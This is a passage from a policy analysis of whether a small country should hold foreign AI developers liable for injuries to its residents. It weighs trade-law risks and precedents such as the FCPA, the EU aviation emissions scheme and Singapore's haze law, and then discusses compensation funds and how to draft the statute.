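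C could defend either measure as necessary to protect health, an exception that the WTO's services agreement allows and the CPTPP incorporates. A government cannot use this exception if it applies its rules inconsistently. Antigua successfully challenged American restrictions on foreign gambling websites in 2005 because American law appeared to let domestic companies take some bets on horse races online. C would have a similar problem if it exempted its own public hospitals' chatbots.

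Even a strong trade case might matter less than it once did. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can often block a final ruling by appealing. The United States has mostly relied on its own trade investigations and tariffs, which C could face even if it complied with every WTO rule.

### What makes the backlash worse

| Case | Was the conduct lawful at home? | Who acted | More than compensation? | Response |
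|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium cartel | Yes, and some governments encouraged it | A private company | Triple damages | Blocking and clawback laws |
| Vitamin cartel | No, in most countries | Foreign buyers | Triple damages | Protests in court |
| Helms–Burton | Yes | Private claimants | Up to triple damages | Blocking, clawback and a WTO complaint |
| Haze in 2026 | No | Singapore's government | Threat of fines | Angry remarks; a gas cut with a disputed cause |
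| EU fine on X | Largely yes | The European Commission | A fine | Visa bans and trade threats |

These five cases are too few, and the factors overlap too much, to show how much each one matters. The clearest difference is whether the home government considered the conduct wrong. Governments defended uranium producers and X much more strongly than they defended vitamin manufacturers. C is in a reasonably good position here because nearly every country makes a careless company pay for a physical injury. Its position is weaker against a developer that followed all of A's safety rules, since A may see the judgment as an attack on those rules.

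Other states also object to damages beyond compensation, and Britain wrote its statute specifically against them. Whether a government or a private person brings the case has a less consistent effect. Private claimants provoked two of the strongest responses, partly because diplomats could not persuade them to stop. But a foreign president has much less reason to object to a private claim for a hospital bill than to a large fine from a regulator.

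Economic weight seems to affect which state gives way more than which state objects. The EU could resist American pressure, but Canada could not, at least over its tax. If A is the United States or China, a small C would have to assume that it would lose any serious trade dispute. Its best protection is to give A little reason to start one, by leaving it to patients to bring claims and limiting awards to their losses. The fifth premise probably holds for such a law. It becomes doubtful if C enforces unpaid judgments by ordering app stores and payment companies to cut off an American or Chinese AI service, because A's government would then see another government shutting one of its companies out of a market.

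## Does unilateral liability strengthen or weaken a treaty?

The sixth premise is that C's law improves on the regional agreement alone, even after counting any damage to cooperation.

Supporters of the law can argue that it gives A and B more reason to agree on a treaty. At present, they lose nothing if talks on compensation stall, because patients in C bear the losses. Once C holds foreign companies liable, those companies face lawsuits under rules that their own governments had no part in writing. If other countries copy C, the companies face several sets of rules. A treaty could then offer them one standard, one court and perhaps a ceiling on damages, so companies that once opposed a treaty might start asking for one.

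Opponents expect the law to damage relations between B and C. B's regulators might stop warning C about unsafe systems if their warnings became evidence against B's companies. Opponents also worry that the law would give both governments an excuse to neglect the treaty. C's ministers could point to the statute whenever victims complained and give up on slow negotiations, while B could say that the patients already had a remedy at home.

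### Bribery: twenty years from statute to treaty

In 1977, the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which prohibits American companies, and foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges, from bribing foreign officials. Germany and Britain had no such ban, and companies there could deduct bribes from their taxes. American companies complained that they would lose contracts to these rivals. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster 2017) shows that officials responded by hardly enforcing the law, bringing 40 cases in its first twenty years.

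Congress meanwhile kept pressing presidents to negotiate a treaty that would bind the competitors too. An attempt at the United Nations in the 1970s failed because of Cold War politics and a dispute over payments to South Africa's apartheid government. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, concluded an anti-bribery convention in 1997. Over the next twenty years, American officials brought 428 cases. The average of the ten largest penalties rose from under $10 million to $484 million, and seven of those ten were against foreign companies.

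Brewster argues that the statute and the treaty depended on each other. The statute gave American politicians and companies a reason to want a treaty. After the treaty, foreign governments stopped obstructing American prosecutions of their companies and began helping with evidence.

The statute was one of several causes of the treaty. By the mid-1990s, economists had shown how much corruption harmed poor countries, several European governments had bribery scandals, and the campaign group Transparency International was lobbying hard. The treaty was also only one cause of the surge in cases. Two of the articles that Brewster cites as evidence of the surge date from March and May 1997, months before governments signed the treaty in December. A 2002 law against corporate fraud also gave prosecutors new tools.

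There is better evidence that one country's enforcement can encourage enforcement elsewhere. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011) compared countries over time and found that those which had experienced an American bribery case were "twenty times more likely" to enforce their own rules. The passage quoted in Washington Monthly's *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law* (2012) refers to the *odds* of a country's first case, rather than the probability. If a country had a 2% chance of enforcing its law, multiplying the odds by twenty would raise that chance to about 29%, rather than 40%. American prosecutors may also have chosen countries where a scandal was already breaking, in which case some of the local prosecutions would have happened anyway.

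C cannot count on the same result. The FCPA mainly burdened American companies, which therefore wanted their foreign rivals to face equal rules. C's law would mainly burden companies from A and B, which might ask their governments to retaliate instead of negotiating a treaty. The United States also had the world's largest economy, and it still waited twenty years for a treaty.

Brewster (2025), in *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, notes that President Trump suspended enforcement of the FCPA in February 2025, before the Justice Department issued new guidelines in June. The convention still obliged the other members to prohibit bribery, an advantage that a unilateral law lacks. If victims rely only on C's statute, a new government in C could take away their protection in the same way.

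### Aviation: a threat that produced a weaker scheme

In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, rich countries agreed to limit airlines' emissions through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. More than ten years later, ICAO still had no binding scheme, and the EU went ahead alone. From January 2012, airlines had to hand over a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted on flights to or from EU airports, although they received most of the permits free. The rule covered the whole journey, so a flight from Beijing to Paris needed permits for emissions over China and Russia.

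The EU's Court of Justice upheld the law, but other governments organised against it. China told its airlines not to take part and reportedly held up orders for Airbus aircraft. In February 2012, more than twenty governments, including China, India, Russia and the United States, met in Moscow and drew up a list of countermeasures. The US Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. In November 2012, the European Commission proposed to suspend the charge for flights to and from countries outside Europe.

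The next year, ICAO agreed to design a global scheme, which it adopted in 2016. Airlines pay to offset only the emissions above a baseline close to the 2019 level, whereas the EU's permits had covered all of a flight's emissions. Until 2027, states can choose whether to take part.

The timing suggests that the EU's threat had some effect, since ICAO moved faster in the four years after the suspension than in the fifteen before it. But airlines had their own reasons to want a single global scheme, and nobody can know what, if anything, ICAO would have adopted without the dispute. Even with 27 countries and a very large market, the EU could not maintain the charge once the main aviation powers united against it.

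Other states would have less reason to unite against C's law than they had against the EU's emissions charge. Their best argument was that the EU was charging for emissions in other countries' airspace, whereas C would compensate only for injuries in C. The outcome of that dispute is still a warning for C, because the EU suspended its charge in return for a promise of a global scheme before its terms had been agreed.

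### Haze: a law and two ratifications

Indonesia's parliament unanimously approved the ASEAN haze agreement on 16 September 2014, six weeks after Singapore passed its haze law. Two researchers at the Singapore Institute of International Affairs called the vote a welcome surprise, because two Indonesian parties had opposed the agreement as late as March, fearing for the country's sovereignty.

Singapore had published its draft law in February, early enough that it could have changed the parties' minds. They might have preferred a regional agreement in which Indonesia had a say to a law made by Singapore alone. But Indonesia had already promised its neighbours in July 2013, after that year's haze, that it would ratify. Think tanks, including the Singapore Institute of International Affairs itself, had lobbied for ratification for years. The parliament was also in its last weeks and had business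 to finish. The order of events fits all of these explanations equally well, and one vote is not enough evidence to tell which of them mattered.

Ratification also did little for victims. The 2015 haze was among the worst on record, and AFP's *Indonesia haze creates regional pollution, but little legal recourse* (October 2026) reported that experts thought neighbouring countries still had few legal options.

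The second ratification is Singapore's own. *Singapore to ratify Asean haze coordination centre agreement* (See, 2026) reports that environment minister Grace Fu told parliament on 3 November 2026 that Singapore would "in the next few days" ratify an agreement to set up an ASEAN haze coordination centre in Indonesia. The agreement needs six ratifications to take effect. Parliament passed the tougher haze law on 4 November. *Singapore rallies behind multilateralism to brace against transboundary haze* (Hanung, 2026) reports that Singapore had also been supporting joint initiatives with its neighbours in July, before the worst of the smoke.

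Singapore strengthened its own haze law and the regional system in the same week, which is reasonable evidence against the fear that a government with its own law will neglect the treaty. It also plans to tell other ASEAN members how it will pursue the companies responsible, according to 包 (2026), in *新加坡将推动东盟设立跨境烟霾防控协调中心*. But the agreement was long delayed, as Eco-Business notes in *Singapore to ratify long-delayed Asean haze centre agreement ahead of 2027 chairmanship*, and Singapore was one of the countries that had not ratified it. It acted after its worst haze in eleven years and shortly before taking over ASEAN's chairmanship, so the haze law probably had little to do with the decision.

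Singapore's ratification also cannot show how such a law affects the country where the harm originates. Indonesia's behaviour in 2026 was mixed. In October it declined Singapore's offer of firefighters (CNA, *Singapore to push for stronger action against haze as 2027 ASEAN chair*, 2026) and cut gas exports during the row, but it also agreed to a joint task force that year.

*Transboundary Haze Pollution in Southeast Asia* (2017) ranks the ASEAN agreement above Singapore's law, despite the agreement's lack of sanctions, because it is neutral and avoids confrontation. The article treats Singapore's law as a useful complement that could strain relations if Singapore used it. This ranking depends on measuring success by Indonesia's willingness to enforce its own laws, and persuasion may well work better for that purpose. If the measure were money paid to victims, the two would rank equally, because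 neither has led to any payments.

### What a company would expect to pay

The effect on companies is easier to reason about than the effect on governments. A simple model, with invented numbers, multiplies four things:

expected payment = chance the court hears the case × chance of proof × share collected × damages

Suppose an AI service causes $100 million of losses in C each year.

| Situation | Court hears the case | Proof | Share collected | Expected payment |
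|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic law | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | $8 million |
| With a presumption | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | $14 million |
| With better collection | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | $28.8 million |
| With both | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | $50.4 million |

If the company could remove the danger for $20 million a year, doing so would save it money in the last two situations but not in the first two. Better collection helps more than the presumption here because collection starts from a lower figure. Compulsory insurance or a deposit would do more than work on the wording of the duty and the presumption, though C's parliament may be tempted to spend most of its effort on that wording.

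A presumption cannot make proof certain, since some defendants will rebut it. In a 2014 example from the Singapore Institute of International Affairs, analysts in Jakarta were fairly sure that a pulpwood company was responsible for fires on its land, until sharper satellite images showed oil palms there. The more likely culprits were outsiders who had moved onto the neglected land to plant their own crop.

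The four numbers also affect one another. If C let its courts hear every case, the first number would rise to 1, but foreign courts might refuse to enforce more of its judgments. If the share collected fell from 0.25 to 0.15 as a result, the expected payment under the basic law would drop from $8 million to $6 million. The model leaves out legal fees and bad publicity, which may affect a company's decisions more than a judgment it can ignore.

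### Leaving the market

The company could also stop serving C. *Policeman for the World*, by Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, predicts a similar response to the FCPA, because a credible threat of penalties makes investment in countries with a high risk of corruption less profitable for every company subject to the law.

Suppose the company earns $20 million a year in C before these costs, and must spend $15 million of it on a representative, insurance and lawyers. If C can collect 90% of what its courts award, staying without changing the service costs another $28.8 million. Removing the danger costs $20 million. The company loses money either way, so it leaves.

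Now suppose a country has ten times as many users, earnings and injuries as C. The company earns $200 million there, still spends $15 million on overheads, and can remove the danger for the same $20 million. That leaves $165 million, so the company stays and makes the service safe. The same law therefore makes the service safer in the large country but causes the company to withdraw it from C.

Losing a general chatbot would hurt C more than losing a dosing service that has safer competitors. Companies do withdraw services, even from fairly large markets. In August 2023, Meta stopped showing news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada because a new law would have made it pay publishers. Google faced the same law and agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

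A small state can gain by following a large one. Once the company has made its service safe for the large country, it can offer the same version in C and pay only the $15 million in overheads, which leaves a profit of $5 million. C should therefore adopt the safety standard of a large market where it can, and keep its own rules for compensation. C would have little say in that standard, however, and the large country's regulators may never have tested the service in C's language or against the drugs that C's doctors prescribe.

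### Costs for companies and other countries

If many countries pass such laws, a company may face conflicting duties. C might require medical services to keep patients' conversations for three years as evidence, while a privacy law elsewhere might require the same company to delete them sooner.

Victims might also recover twice. Eco-Business' *Haze victims in Malaysia and Singapore can take polluters to court* presents suing in Indonesia's courts as a promising route. A café owner who won damages there could still have a claim under Singapore's law for the same lost profits.

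American bribery settlements offer a solution. In 2022, the Swiss company ABB settled charges that it had bribed officials at South Africa's state electricity company. The US Justice Department set ABB's penalty at $315 million but, as Brewster describes, collected $72.5 million after deducting amounts for other authorities. The largest deduction was the $157.5 million that ABB paid to South Africa, the country the bribery had harmed. The department also deducted $11 million each for Switzerland and Germany, and $63 million for another American agency.

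Rich states would still do better than poor ones because they have better-funded courts, more company assets to seize and larger markets from which they can threaten to exclude companies. If only rich states pass these laws, companies might sell their safest services there and older, less tested ones elsewhere. Separate national laws would not help patients in states too small or too poor to enforce them.

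### Compensation funds and channelled liability

Tran looks at two international arrangements that might avoid some of these problems. The first is a pooled fund that pays victims without requiring proof of fault. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization and its partners set up one for people injured by vaccines. It covered countries with weak courts and little insurance, where C's approach is least useful.

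Tran points out that governments had a public-health reason to support the vaccine scheme, whereas AI companies mostly pursue profit. If taxpayers paid for a fund for AI injuries, the companies would keep the profits and have less reason to take care. Few scholars want governments to bear the whole cost unless those governments are closely involved in the activity.

A fund like the one for oil spills would be a better source of money. Companies that import large amounts of oil by sea finance an international fund, which pays the difference when a tanker owner's insurance cannot cover a spill. C could similarly charge businesses at home for the AI services they buy, with higher charges for riskier uses. The fund would pay the patients quickly and then pursue the developer and the deployer itself. This requires no power over anyone abroad, but C's own businesses would bear much of the cost,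 and foreign companies would feel pressure only if making their services safer lowered the charge.

The second arrangement is channelled strict liability, under which one party pays for the harm, no matter who was at fault. Treaties on nuclear accidents place all liability on the reactor's operator. According to Tran, the Paris Convention backs this liability with at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from the member states together. Victims know whom to sue and can expect money to be available.

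Choosing the equivalent of the reactor operator for AI is much harder. The deployer deals with the patients but may be a start-up that one serious error would bankrupt. The developer is usually richer but may know nothing about the medical service. Tran considers the choice close to impossible in practice. That seems too pessimistic for the blood-thinner case, where C could channel claims to the deployer and require insurance for the full amount. But if patients could then sue nobody else, a developer that had ignored its own test results would escape liability. Germany and Austria raised the same objection about negligent suppliers when states negotiated the nuclear rules.

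The nuclear treaties also generally send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. An AI treaty might define that as the country where the company runs its system, so the patients would have to sue in B. Such treaties protect only their members' residents. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union belonged to neither of the two nuclear liability conventions and paid other countries nothing. C would need A to join any AI version, and Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make that difficult.

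### Several small states together

Joint action by small states needs fewer signatures. Suppose ten countries like C passed the same law and accepted a single representative and insurance policy for all ten. The company in the earlier example would have $200 million in earnings at stake and pay the $15 million in overheads once. It would stay and fix the service, as it would for one large country. The ten could also enforce one another's judgments, so a company with property in any of them would find it harder to avoid paying.

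Eight Pacific island states have done something similar with tuna. They sell foreign fleets the right to fish in their waters by the day, and they agreed on a minimum price so that fleets could not push one state's price down by threatening to fish in another's waters. Their income from the fees rose from about $60 million in 2010 to roughly $500 million a year by the end of the decade. But an AI company needs any particular group of small countries much less than the fleets need these waters, which hold much of the world's tuna. A could also offer one member a trade deal to leave the group.

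A joint law might still be the best preparation for a treaty, because the members would already have agreed on the standard, the presumption and the insurance. B could also join without accepting rules that C had written alone.

### Writing the law as a backstop

C's law is a backstop only if it does not apply when the regional agreement works. C first has to choose the trigger, the event that lets patients use the statute. If C's minister had to declare that the agreement had failed, every case would begin with an accusation against B, and a cautious minister might never make one. C could instead set a deadline for each claim. The patients would notify the company and whatever body handles complaints under the agreement, and could sue under the statute if nobody had paid or made a binding offer within six months. From the day of the notice, the companies would have to preserve their logs,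 and the time limit for suing would stop running.

A is outside the agreement, so its companies would not ordinarily get this waiting period. A could object under the WTO's agreement on services, which generally prohibits favouring one foreign country's suppliers over another's. C should therefore offer the same waiting period to companies from any country that gives foreign patients an equivalent way to claim. This would also give A a reason to provide such a way to claim.

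C's courts should deduct any compensation that a patient has already received for the same injury. A patient who lost $25,000 and had collected $10,000 in A would get $15,000. The courts should deduct only the money received, because a company might otherwise arrange a token settlement at home to block claims elsewhere. Similarly, Brewster explains that American prosecutors are reluctant to defer to foreign bribery settlements because companies would look for the most lenient country.

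C could encourage B's regulators to keep sharing confidential warnings by barring patients from using them as evidence, while still letting patients demand the companies' own logs and test results. The EU has a comparable rule for cartels. Victims cannot obtain the confession a company made in return for leniency, but they can obtain documents that existed before it. Some patients would lose useful evidence, but that is acceptable if the warnings prevent other injuries. To discourage the government from neglecting the treaty, the statute could also require the minister to report to parliament each year on negotiations for a better agreement, though a minister could comply with a report that has little substance.

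The sunset clause, which ends the law once an agreement replaces it, needs the most care. If the law lapsed as soon as states signed any agreement, A and B could end it by signing one as weak as the present ones. C should suspend the law only for companies from states that are bound to pay C's injured residents or enforce C's court judgments, and only after the arrangement has begun to pay claims. The law should apply again if payments stop. Patients injured before the suspension should keep their claims, so that a company cannot escape a pending lawsuit because its government has joined a treaty.
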